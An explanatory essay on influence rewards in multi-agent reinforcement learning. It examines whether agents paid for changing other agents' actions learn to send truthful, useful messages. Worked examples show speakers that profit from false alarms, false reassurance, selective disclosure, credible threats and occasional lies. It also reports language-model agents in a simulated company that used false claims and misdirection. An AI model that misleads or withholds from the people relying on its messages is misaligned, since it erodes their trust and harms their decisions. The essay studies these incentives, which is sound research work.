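# Influence rewards in communication channels: do agents learn to send useful truths or messages that merely get a reaction?

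## What an influence reward is and the question it raises

An influence reward is a reward that an artificial agent receives during training for changing what other agents do. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs share an environment and each learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. When the agents can send one another messages, the sender (the speaker) earns this reward in proportion to how much its message shifts the action probabilities of the agent that receives it (the listener). The reward does not depend on whether the message is accurate or whether the listener gains from it. The researchers who proposed the reward argued that this omission is harmless because a listener that learns from its own results will stop reacting to messages that do not help it.

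In reinforcement learning, an agent observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then makes actions that led to high reward more likely by adjusting the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Reward that comes from the task itself, such as a point for each apple collected, is called the environmental reward.

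A communication channel gives each agent a second choice at every step. The agent picks one symbol from a small set, and the other agents receive it as part of their input at the next step. The symbols have no meaning at first. The fourth symbol comes to mean "apples in the north" only if speakers tend to send it when apples have grown there and listeners tend to go north when they receive it. Communication therefore needs both what Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call positive signalling and what they call positive listening. Positive signalling means that a speaker's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, and positive listening means that a listener's behaviour changes with the messages it receives.

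### Cheap talk and the unused channel

Economists call these messages cheap talk. Sending them carries no penalty, they do not bind the speaker, and the listener cannot verify them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) takes these three properties from earlier work in economics. Such a message affects the world only through what listeners choose to do after receiving it.

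Self-interested agents often do not use a cheap-talk channel, partly for strategic reasons. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both. In equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges its information falls into, and signalling is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar. In *Cheap Talk*, an MIT course lecture, Wolitzky (2024) gives a small example. The speaker knows a number, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The listener tries to match the number, while the speaker does best if the listener's choice is 3/16 above it. If the listener believed every report, a speaker that saw 0 would report 1/4, because the listener's choice would then miss the speaker's preferred point by 1/16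 instead of 3/16. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium. A less precise report ("low half" or "high half") can be part of an equilibrium for some probabilities of the four numbers.

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. When the two parties' interests are directly opposed, no other equilibrium leaves either of them better off.

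Learning agents show much the same pattern. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each agent's valuation of the items hidden from the other. Agents that each maximised their own reward obtained 0.75 of the best possible joint reward when they could exchange arbitrary symbols and 0.77 when they had no channel, a difference much smaller than the variation between games. Their messages consisted mostly of one repeated symbol. Agents that received the sum of both rewards did use the channel, reaching 0.99 with it and 0.95 without it. Cao and colleagues suspected that the selfish agents failed to communicate partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so no agent could punish another for a misleading message.

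Shared interests do not guarantee success either, because the learning itself is a second obstacle. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) observed in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents often left the channel unused even when they all received the same reward. An untrained speaker sends symbols at random. The listener gains nothing from random symbols, so it learns to disregard them, and the speaker then gets no feedback about which symbols to send. A slight regularity on either side does not always break this deadlock, because if a task has a single best course of action without messages, the listener should ignore any messages that are close to random. The bonuses that experimenters commonly add to keep agents exploring make the problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards randomness. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a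 Continuous Setting* (2023) describes the same problem, with agents that disregard the channel and act only on their own observations.

### The reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered a way out of the deadlock. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had relied on hand-made rewards for a particular environment or had let agents see one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues instead paid the speaker for having an effect on its listeners. The speaker's reward is

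r = αe + βc

where e is the speaker's own environmental reward, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the experimenter sets. Each agent has two policies. The policy for acting in the world learns from e alone, and the policy for choosing symbols learns from r. In one of the two games that they tried, the best setting they found had α at zero, so the choice of symbols there answered to influence and nothing else.

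The calculation of c starts from the listener's action probabilities given the message that the speaker actually sent. It then substitutes the other messages that the speaker might have sent in the same situation, works out the listener's action probabilities for each, and averages them, giving more weight to messages that the speaker was more likely to send. The average describes how the listener would behave, as far as an outsider could tell, without knowledge of which message had arrived. The influence reward is the gap between the two sets of probabilities, added up over all listeners:

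c = Σ D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ]

Here m is the message, a is the listener's action, s is the listener's own situation, and p(a | s) is the probability of a averaged over possible messages. The calculation depends on how the listener would respond to messages the speaker never sent, so it requires access to the listener's policy or a good model of it.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, p, lies from another, q:

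D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [ p(a) / q(a) ]

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Bits also measure entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. The formula for entropy is −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice whose outcome is certain has 0.

Suppose a listener stands at a fork and the speaker sends "red" and "blue" equally often. The listener always goes left after red and right after blue, so averaged over the two messages, it goes each way half the time. When the speaker sends red, the probability of going left is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so the speaker's reward is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The term for going right is zero. If the listener responded less consistently, going left three times in four after red and right three times in four after blue, the reward for sending red would be 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25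 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. If the listener behaves the same whatever it receives, the speaker gets no reward.

Averaged over many messages, c equals the mutual information between message and action, which is the number of bits by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about what the listener will do. In the first version of the fork, the message reduces uncertainty about the listener's turn from 1 bit to 0, so c averages 1 bit. Jaques and colleagues prove this equality for influence through actions, and the same algebra applies to messages.

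If the apples are on the left-hand path, the speaker sends red, the listener goes left and eats, and the speaker earns 1 bit. If the apples are moved to the right-hand path and nothing else changes, the listener still goes left on red but finds nothing, and the speaker still earns 1 bit. The term c includes neither the location of the apples nor the number the listener collects. The other half of the formula, e, doesn't include them either, because it counts the speaker's own apples.

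Eccles and colleagues, who used a quantity closely related to c as a training bonus for listeners, acknowledged this. They noted that most ways of making actions depend on messages are "actively unhelpful to the task", especially before the speaker has a good code. They expected the bonus only to bring the channel into use, after which ordinary learning from the environmental reward could find a useful code.

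### The argument that listeners would ignore useless messages

Jaques and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded influence through physical actions, and they conceded that an agent might earn this reward in an uncooperative way. For instance, an agent that stands in a narrow passage changes where others walk, whether or not they benefit. The researchers argued that messages don't have this problem, and gave two reasons.

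A message doesn't block anyone's path or move any apples, so the listener can ignore it if it finds no value in it. The listener's action policy is also trained only on its own environmental reward. They therefore argued that the listener will change its intended action only if the message contains information that helps it get that reward, and hypothesized that influential communication must provide useful information to the listener.

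Suppose that, at the fork, the speaker starts to send red and blue at random while the listener can look and see where the apples are. A listener that keeps turning left on red now collects fewer apples than one that relies on its own view. Training therefore lowers the probability of turning left on red, the gap between the two sets of probabilities closes, and the speaker stops receiving the influence reward. To keep receiving it, the speaker has to send messages that listeners benefit from acting on. Jaques and colleagues added that the agents must meet repeatedly, so that a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence over time. They wrote that this may not hold in one-shot encounters. They also reported that the agents most influenced by messages tended to get more reward, which they took as support.

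The first step is hard to dispute for a channel of bare symbols. The argument depends mainly on the second, which conflates two claims. One is that training on environmental reward pushes the listener towards responses that increase its reward, which is true by construction. The other is that the listener responds to a message only if that message helps it, which would require training to have already eliminated unhelpful responses. A listener that is still learning, or that has stopped learning, can keep reacting to messages that reduce the number of apples it collects. Training also acts on the average result of responding to a symbol in a given situation, so the listener can keep responding to a symbol that usually helps but sometimes misleads it.

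### The exchange of 2019

In 2019 the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, carried a summary of the paper by a contributor named Cody. It described the information that speakers send as "presumed to be truthful and beneficial since otherwise it would subsequently be ignored". The mention of truthfulness went beyond the paper's hypothesis, which concerned usefulness, although Jaques and colleagues had also argued that agents would not gain from lying in repeated play. Cody found it interesting that rewarding agents for influencing others, rather than for helping them, could produce apparently altruistic behaviour.

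A commenter asked what "beneficial" means here and whether true information can do harm. In the commenter's example, an agent hears that pressing a certain button will lose it 100 points, becomes curious, and presses it. The commenter also wondered whether "truthful" allows partial truths and lies by omission, and worried that a speaker rewarded for each change of behaviour might reveal what it knows bit by bit. It could say that option B is better than option A, later that C is better than B, and so on, when it could have named option Z at the start.

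The respondent repeated the defence that we should expect the information to be true and useful, because the other agents would otherwise learn over time to ignore it, and ignored information earns no influence reward. The respondent thought most of the reader's other questions were hard to answer from the paper, or even with access to the trained agents. Asked later whether "useful" meant a local or a global improvement, the respondent said the answer was not clear.

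The reply does not adequately answer the worry about rationing. Each announcement in the sequence is true and leaves the listener better off than before, so a listener that learns from its own reward has no reason to ignore any of them. The listener loses out by hearing about option Z much later instead of now, but that loss gives it no reason to disregard the next message. The button case is less damaging to the defence because an agent that loses 100 points out of curiosity can learn from the experience, though only after the loss.

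The same respondent also questioned what the experiments could prove. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players each earn $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $3 and its partner nothing. If one player is promised an extra $5 a round for always cooperating, that player will cooperate every time and the other will defect every time. Neither has learned cooperation, because the extra payment has changed the game. An influence reward might similarly change a game about shared apples by giving some agents a reason to spend time signalling and harvest less. The group would then do better even if the messages were of little use to their recipients, and any other reward that kept agents away from the apples might work as well. A rise in the group's total reward is therefore weak evidence that the messages are useful. Comparing the listener's own reward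 with the channel open and closed is a more direct test.

### Evidence that bears on the dispute

Signalling theory can show whether a message that does not benefit the listener could keep influencing a listener that has fully adapted to the speaker. It does not show how long that adaptation takes or how much reward the speaker receives in the meantime. Experiments with small learning agents can measure both, because the experimenter can track influence alongside the listener's reward throughout training and choose how far the two agents' interests diverge.

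When the speaker is a language model, its words already have meanings, and the people or models that read them bring habits of response they formed elsewhere. The speaker can therefore benefit from those habits without having built up any trust of its own. Animal alarm calls and online feeds that rank posts by the reactions they draw allow study over longer periods, because listeners have had generations or years to learn to ignore what does not help them. In these cases, the observer usually has to infer what the listener gained, because its reward cannot be read directly.

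## What "truthful" and "beneficial" mean, and how a true message can do harm

### Truth for invented symbols

A message is truthful if it moves a listener who knows the speaker's habits towards an accurate belief. This is the workable test for invented symbols because an observer can interpret them only from the speaker's habits, whereas anyone who knows English can check the sentence "there are apples in the north" against the world.

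Take the fork again, with apples on the left path on half of all days and on the right path on the other half. The speaker sends red on 90% of the left-hand days and on 30% of the right-hand days, and it sends blue the rest of the time. A listener that knows these rates can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After red, the probability that the apples are on the left is

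(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the apples are on the left, red was truthful, and it raised the probability the listener gives to the left from 0.5 to 0.75. If they are on the right, red moved the listener just as far in the wrong direction. Truthfulness is therefore a property of a message on a particular occasion, not of the symbol itself. Over many days the accurate messages outweigh the misleading ones, and the probability this listener gives to the apples' actual location averages about 0.69, compared with 0.5 when it hears nothing. If a listener knows the speaker's habits exactly, messages cannot lower this average, whatever those habits are.

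By this test, a speaker that sends red only when the apples are on the right is as truthful as one that does the opposite. When the messages are in English, truthfulness can differ from literal accuracy. A forecaster who says "certainly" whenever the chance of rain is 60% is saying something literally false, but a listener who knows this habit still gets the right estimate.

Omission is harder to classify because silence can also carry information, and whether it deceives depends on the speaker's usual practice. Suppose the left path has a pit on 20% of days. If the speaker never mentions pits, its silence leaves the listener's estimate at 20%. If the speaker warns of nine in ten pits and never raises a false alarm, its silence lowers the estimate to about 2%. When this second speaker sees a pit and sends nothing, the silence misleads the listener as badly as a false "all clear" would.

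A message can also make one belief more accurate and another less accurate. If a speaker normally sends red only when the left path has apples and no pit, then sending red when the path has both improves the listener's belief about the apples but worsens its belief about the pit. Calling a message truthful therefore requires specifying which belief is meant, and this should usually be the belief the listener's choice depends on.

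Checking a message for literal accuracy does little to reveal omissions of this kind. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, built a simulated company in which language-model agents divided up work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees had told friends in confidence that they wanted to avoid a certain colleague, and the agent chairing the discussion pressed the other agents for concrete reasons.

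Taraz and colleagues called an answer a false claim if it contradicted the agent's own information, and misdirection if it put forward a true consideration in place of the real reason. Of the 135 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that tried to avoid the colleague, a language model classified 107 as doing one or the other. Nobody had told the agents to deceive, and they received no influence reward, so the result does not show what such a reward would do. The definition of "truthful" matters here because a check that looked only for false claims would miss all the misdirection.

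### Beneficial compared with what?

The commenter who asked in 2019 whether "useful" meant a local or a global improvement was right that the word is ambiguous. The difference can be large, as in the example of the speaker that reveals its information gradually. Suppose option A is worth 0 points per step, B 1, C 2, and so on up to Z, which is worth 25 (the values are invented). The listener knows only about A. At each step the speaker names the next option in the alphabet, and the listener switches to it.

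After 25 steps the listener has collected 1 + 2 + ... + 25 = 325 points. It would have collected nothing without a channel, and 25 × 25 = 625 points if the speaker had named Z at the start. If the listener had ignored one message and then followed the next, it would have lost 1 point. Each message therefore helps the listener compared with ignoring it, and the whole series helps compared with having no channel, but the listener still collects 300 points fewer than it would have with a full and truthful report.

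Training on environmental reward makes only the first of these comparisons, because the listener can act on a message or ignore it but never experiences a world without the channel or with a more forthcoming speaker. The defence of influence rewards therefore shows, at most, that responding to a message is better than ignoring it. It does not show that the listener is better off with the channel, though readers can easily take it that way.

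"Beneficial" can also mean that messages help on average or that every message helps, and that they help the listener or the whole group. A forecast that is right nine days in ten is useful on average, even to someone who gets soaked on the tenth. A message that leads one agent to the last apples helps that agent but leaves none for the others looking for them.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

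It is a theorem that information never has negative value for a single person who maximises expected utility. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes.) Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) explain briefly that the person can ignore information that does not improve the outcome. Jaques and colleagues made much the same argument about listeners.

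Write u(a, s) for the payoff from action a when the world is in state s, m for the message, and E for an average. The best that the person can expect without the message, and then with it, is

without: max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]

with: average over m of ( max over a of E[ u(a, s) | m ] )

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first. Someone who hears the message could still take the action that would have been best without it, whatever the message says, and earn exactly the first amount. They would choose a different action only if it looked at least as good.

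Suppose the correct path at the fork is worth one apple. Without a message, the listener finds the apple half the time. With the speaker's imperfect code, it hears red on 60% of days and goes left, which is correct with probability 0.75. It hears blue on the other 40% and goes right, which is correct with probability 0.875. The code raises the listener's average from 0.5 apples to 0.8.

Stanford's *Value-of-Information* adds that information has no value to someone who will not change their decision. If the apples are on the left on 95% of days, they are still on the left with probability 0.73 after a blue message, so the listener should go left whatever it hears. The messages are still informative and truthful, but they are useless, and their influence reward is zero. A message can help an optimal listener acting alone only if it changes the listener's choice, and such a change cannot lower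 the listener's expected payoff. Influence and benefit therefore go together here, much as the defence requires.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result, which compares any two sources of information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses that the second makes possible. Blackwell proved that the first experiment is more informative if someone can imitate the second's results by randomly scrambling the first's, without looking at the world again. He proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent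 Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. Scrambling a message completely leaves only noise, so any message is at least as good as none.

Philosophers usually credit the result about free evidence to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the argument to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey as another forerunner.

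The theorem assumes that the listener knows the speaker's code, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. It also assumes that the message changes nothing important except the listener's beliefs. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases that fail this last condition. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing between them, because knowing would spoil the novel. Wheeler describes the standard reply that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases, so they are not exceptions to a rule about information without one.

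*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also describes a case with a reliable predictor. A person must choose between two boxes and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The person thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, the person will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, the person will feel sure that the predictor foresaw it and will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by the original estimate. That estimate is the right one for deciding whether to look if people should judge a choice only by what it causes, since looking now cannot change what is in the boxes. Looking is therefore a bad idea, because it would persuade the person to take the less valuable box even though the weather has nothing to do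 with the money.

Influence rewards are used in settings with several agents, where others routinely respond to what a listener does and sometimes to what they think it knows. Because of these responses, a true message can leave even a perfectly rational listener worse off.

### A true announcement that prevents sharing

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of two agents will win a prize of 100, and each is equally likely to win. Each agent's utility is the square root of what it receives, so it prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the two make a binding agreement to split the prize equally, each gets a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If a speaker truthfully announces the winner before they agree, the winner no longer has a reason to share. The winner then gets a utility of √100 = 10 and the loser gets 0, so each agent's expected utility before the announcement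 is only 5. Before learning who won, both agents would therefore have preferred that the speaker stay silent, even though they understand the message and respond sensibly to it.

Neither agent can escape by being the only one to ignore the announcement. An agent that shared whenever it won, while the other kept its own winnings, would get 7.07 half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of 3.54. Training on its own reward would push it away from sharing. Agents that meet repeatedly could do better by agreeing to share, and to stop for good with anyone who refuses once. That agreement can hold here if each agent values the next round at least 59% as much as the current one. But the agents would then be relying on the threat of punishment, not on the listener's freedom to ignore useless messages.

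Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) analysed people who have 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 (60% probability) or 80 (40%) next year. They can trade claims on next year's corn, but they cannot store corn or grow more. Because everyone in the basic model is alike, nobody ends up trading. If an outsider tells all of them which harvest is coming, only the prices of the claims change. Expected utility is 9.5370 with or without the announcement, and Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such foreknowledge.

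The announcement becomes harmful when people hold different claims and hear the news before they can trade. The news then makes some of them richer and others poorer, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Hirshleifer showed that risk-averse people in this position would pay the outsider to keep quiet, just as the two agents with the prize would.

He also found limits to the effect. If people have already traded to protect themselves, and have not speculated, the news does no harm and has no value. If they can still choose what to produce, public news has a real benefit. In his example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to gain 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the investment will pay off in a good year or in a bad one. Announcing which kind of year is coming lets everyone choose the investment that will pay off. This gain may or may not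 outweigh the added risk.

The model's most relevant case for influence rewards is that of a person who alone learns the news. Trading on it quietly raises their expected utility from 9.5370 to 10.2100. They can raise it to 10.8830 by first buying claims on the coming harvest and then letting the price rise as others learn the truth. Hirshleifer noted that someone who has bought the claims has every incentive to publish the information. They profit from telling the truth because it moves other people, even though in a world of pure exchange the information is worth nothing to the community as a whole.

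### A credible threat

A listener has 10 apples, and a speaker threatens to destroy them all unless the listener hands over 4. If the speaker would carry out the threat, the message is true. The listener should then obey, because it keeps 6 apples instead of none, and a listener that learns from reward will learn to obey. But if the speaker had known that the listener could not receive messages, it would have had no reason to make the threat, and the listener would still have 10 apples.

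Many threats are not true at first, because carrying them out would hurt both the person making them and the target. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how people get around this by changing their own incentives. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he can honestly tell the seller that he will not go above $16,000. The seller loses the chance of a better price by believing a true statement.

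A threat also has to reach its target. According to Schelling, a person who is unavailable for messages, or who destroys the channel, may deter the threat even when the purpose is obvious. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, he noted, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom without a way to contact friends or relatives. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from his later book, includes the case of a business that hands its debts to a collecting agency and so no longer hears its debtors' pleas or threats. Cutting off contact has to happen before the other side commits itself to the threat.

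Ignoring a threat is therefore much worse for the listener than being unreachable. The listener gets 0 if it ignores the threat and 10 if the speaker knows in advance that threats cannot get through. A listener that always refused might eventually teach the speaker to stop, if each act of destruction also reduced the speaker's own reward. But the listener would first earn nothing for several rounds in a row, and a learner that adjusts to its recent rewards would probably give in before the speaker stopped.

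A threat requires a speaker with some means of doing damage and some reason to use it, because cheap talk does not bind the speaker. In Jaques and colleagues' design, the influence reward did not train the speaker's physical actions, so it gave the speaker no direct reason to punish anyone. The example applies more strongly to an agent whose messages and physical actions are both trained with the same influence reward.

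### A resource that several agents can exploit

A true message can do harm even when the speaker has no power over anyone and the listeners have made no agreement. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a speaker truthfully tells five agents about a resource that none of them had found. Each agent that exploits it earns 2 points but also makes all five lose 1 point each, for instance by wearing out a shared pasture.

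Each agent gains 2 − 1 = 1 by acting, whatever the others do. If all five act, each gets 2 − 5 = −3. An agent that held back while the other four acted would get −4. If the speaker had sent nothing, each would have got 0.

As soon as one agent acts on the news, it gains 1 and the other four lose 1 each, so the listener benefits but the group loses 3 overall. Similarly, in a game about shared apples, accurate reports of where the apples are could speed up overharvesting.

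The prize, the threat and the shared resource have the same structure. The table gives the expected payoff to one agent in each case.

| Case | No message | Agents respond in their own interest | One agent ignores the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize announced before sharing | 7.07 | 5 | 3.54 |
| Credible threat | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared resource | 0 | −3 | −4 |

Training compares the last two columns and correctly favours responding. The harm is the difference between the first two columns, and nothing the listener can choose would return it to the first. These cases are counterexamples to the argument that listeners would ignore harmful messages. The messages are true and the listeners have fully adapted to them, yet the messages continue to influence listeners who would all be better off without them. A researcher could detect the harm by closing the channel and measuring the listeners'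 rewards again, but the listeners' own training includes no such test.

### Listeners with other motives or mistaken habits

In the commenter's example of the button that deducts 100 points, the harm comes from the listener's own incentives. Suppose the listener's designers gave it a curiosity bonus, an extra training reward for trying unfamiliar things, which shrinks as they become familiar. Let the bonus for the nth press be 300/√n.

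The first press earns the listener a bonus of 300 and loses it 100 points of environmental reward, a net gain of 200. The bonus falls to about 106 by the eighth press and exactly 100 by the ninth, which would only offset the loss. The listener therefore presses the button eight times, losing 800 points of environmental reward and earning about 1,311 in bonuses. Its total training reward rises by about 511, even though the presses only lower its reward in the task.

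Jaques and colleagues assumed that the listener's actions are trained on environmental reward alone, so this does not refute their argument. It does show how much the argument depends on that assumption. A listener with a curiosity bonus learns to ignore messages that lower the sum of points and bonuses, but some messages raise the sum while lowering the points. After eight presses, the news about this button no longer changes what the listener does, and the speaker earns no more influence from it. But the speaker could then mention a second button, and then a third, and the listener could lose another 800 points on each.

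Listeners may also draw the wrong conclusions from a truthful source. In the fork example, the apples are on the left on 95% of days, so a listener that always goes left finds them 95% of the time. If it instead follows the speaker's code literally, going left on red and right on blue, it finds them only 89% of the time. The speaker has gained influence over a listener that now finds fewer apples. A listener that allowed for how rarely the apples are on the right would have lost nothing.

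People make errors of this general kind. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that many of the leading alternatives to Bayes' rule that economists use to describe how people revise their beliefs conflict with Blackwell's result. These include rules describing "conservative" reasoners, who can strictly prefer less information to more, and people biased towards confirming what they already believe.

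A learning agent has some protection against such mistakes. After blue, going left succeeds 73% of the time and going right only 27%, so enough experience of the fork should correct the habit. This supports the defence in the long run, provided the listener keeps learning and meets the fork often. Someone who reads a single message may get no such correction, and neural networks can also fail to learn for reasons of their own.

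### A speaker that is usually right

The remaining example is compatible with everything in the defence. A speaker sends 20 messages that look alike to the listener. Nineteen are correct and earn the listener 1 point each, but one is a lie and loses it 10 points. The listener ends up with 19 − 10 = 9 points, or 0.45 per message, so it should keep responding if it has no better source. This is more than it would get with no channel, but less than the 20 points it would have earned with an honest speaker.

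The lie survives because training acts on the average outcome across messages. If the listener can observe something that distinguishes the lie, such as the time of day or the kind of choice at stake, it can learn to disregard the speaker in those cases and trust it in others. Otherwise, the listener must respond to all of the messages or to none of them.

The argument that useless messages lose their influence still holds, because the source as a whole is useful. But it can support only the claim that a speaker's messages help on average. It gives no assurance about any particular message, even one on which a great deal depends. A speaker that gains from an occasional lie also has some room to lie more often, because with these payoffs the listener does best to keep responding as long as fewer than 1 message in 11 is a lie. A speaker can use that margin to exaggerate alarms, or to deliberately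 mix favourable and unfavourable cases, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion.

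## What a speaker paid only for influence should send, in theory

A speaker whose messages help on average can mix in some false ones without its listener starting to ignore it. How many false messages it should send depends on how it is rewarded, and a small example is enough to calculate this for an influence reward. The example's numbers are invented, and the results are original calculations, not findings from a published paper.

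A speaker can see whether a predator is near, but a listener cannot. A predator is near on 5% of occasions. The speaker raises an alarm or stays silent, and the listener then flees or stays. If the listener flees, it loses 1 point in feeding time, whether or not there is a predator. If it stays, it loses 10 points when there is a predator and nothing otherwise. When the probability of a predator is q, a listener that stays loses 10q points on average, so it should flee if q is at least 10%.

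Without a channel, the risk is always 5%. The listener stays and loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per occasion. If the speaker raises the alarm exactly when it sees a predator, the listener flees on 5% of occasions and its average loss falls by nine-tenths, to 0.05 points.

### The pay for a false alarm

The influence reward compares the listener's response to the message it received with its average response over the messages it might have received. Suppose for now that the average weights each message by how often the speaker sends it in the long run. With truthful alarms, the listener flees on 5% of occasions. An alarm raises the probability of fleeing from 0.05 to 1, which pays the speaker log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. Silence raises the probability of staying from 0.95 to 1, which pays log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits. The speaker's average is

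0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.286 bits

When there is no predator, the listener would flee from a false alarm just as it does from a real predator, so the speaker's reward would be about 58 times as large for a false alarm as for truthful silence. A speaker that learns from this reward should start to raise false alarms.

As it raises more of them, each one pays less, because fleeing becomes a more ordinary thing for the listener to do. Let x be the share of occasions on which the speaker raises the alarm, and suppose it still raises one for every real predator. The risk after an alarm is then 0.05/x. As long as the listener responds to alarms, its average loss is x, since it flees that often and never meets a predator unprepared. The speaker's average reward is the entropy of the listener's choice:

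H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

| Occasions with an alarm | Alarms that are false | Bits per alarm | Bits per silence | Average bits | Listener's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 50% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 80% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 90.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At a rate of 50%, the risk after an alarm is exactly 10%, and the listener is just willing to flee. At 51%, the risk falls below 10%, so a well-informed listener ignores the alarm and the speaker earns nothing. The best rate for the speaker is therefore 50%, where nine alarms in ten are false. The speaker then earns 3.5 times as much influence as a truthful one, and the listener loses 0.5 points per occasion, the same as with no channel.

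The messages now have more effect but contain less information about predators. A message reduces the listener's uncertainty about the predator by 0.286 bits when alarms are truthful, but by only 0.052 bits when the speaker sends alarms on half of all occasions. Influence and information about the world were equal when alarms were truthful because the listener fled exactly when there was a predator. The additional influence comes from the listener also fleeing when there is none.

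The example shows a limit to Jaques and colleagues' argument that unreliable speakers lose influence in repeated play. The speaker does lose influence if it sends too many false alarms, but up to that point, sending many of them increases its influence. Their hypothesis that influential messages must be useful also holds only in a weak form here. At 50%, the listener is indifferent between responding and not responding. If the speaker stops at 49%, the listener strictly prefers to respond and gains 0.01 points per occasion over having no channel, while the speaker still gets more than 0.999 bits of influence.

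The reward favours whichever response would otherwise be rare, which need not be the response to an alarm. Suppose predators are present on 80% of occasions, so the listener flees by default and loses 1 point each time. A truthful "all clear" on the other 20% would earn the speaker 2.32 bits, against 0.32 for an alarm, so this speaker has an incentive to give false reassurance. The listener will believe an "all clear" as long as no more than one in ten is false. If the speaker sends as many false ones as that limit allows, the listener stays on 22% of occasions and still loses 1 point on average, the same as with no channel.

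### Which other messages the speaker might have sent

All these figures depend on the weights in the average. The long-run frequencies reflect the listener's view, because the listener cannot see the predator and, before a message arrives, can expect an alarm only as often as the speaker usually raises one.

The average could instead weight each message by the probability that the speaker would send it, given what it sees on that occasion. A truthful speaker that sees a predator raises the alarm with probability 1, so the average includes only the listener's response to an alarm. That is also the response to the message the speaker sent, so the gap between the two is zero. The same is true when there is no predator and the speaker stays silent. A fully predictable truthful speaker therefore earns no influence reward, even though its messages save the listener 0.45 points per occasion.

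The speaker that raises the alarm on half of all occasions does much better. It still earns nothing when a predator is present, because it always raises the alarm then. On the other 95% of occasions it raises the alarm with probability 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474, and earns the entropy of that choice, 0.998 bits. Its average is 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.95 bits. It could earn slightly more, about 0.96 bits, by randomly failing to announce about 8% of predators and reducing its false alarms to match. The listener would again lose 0.5.

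This second version rewards unpredictability. While the listener keeps responding to alarms, the speaker gets the most reward by choosing every message with a coin toss, whether or not it sees a predator. A message chosen that way carries no information, so a well-informed listener would ignore it. If the listener responds to only some alarms, or in any other fixed way, the mixture of messages that brings the most reward is still the same with a predator as without one, so a speaker that adjusts towards that mixture ends up telling the listener nothing. Under long-run weights, the reward didn't depend on whether messages were true, but here it penalises any reliable code.

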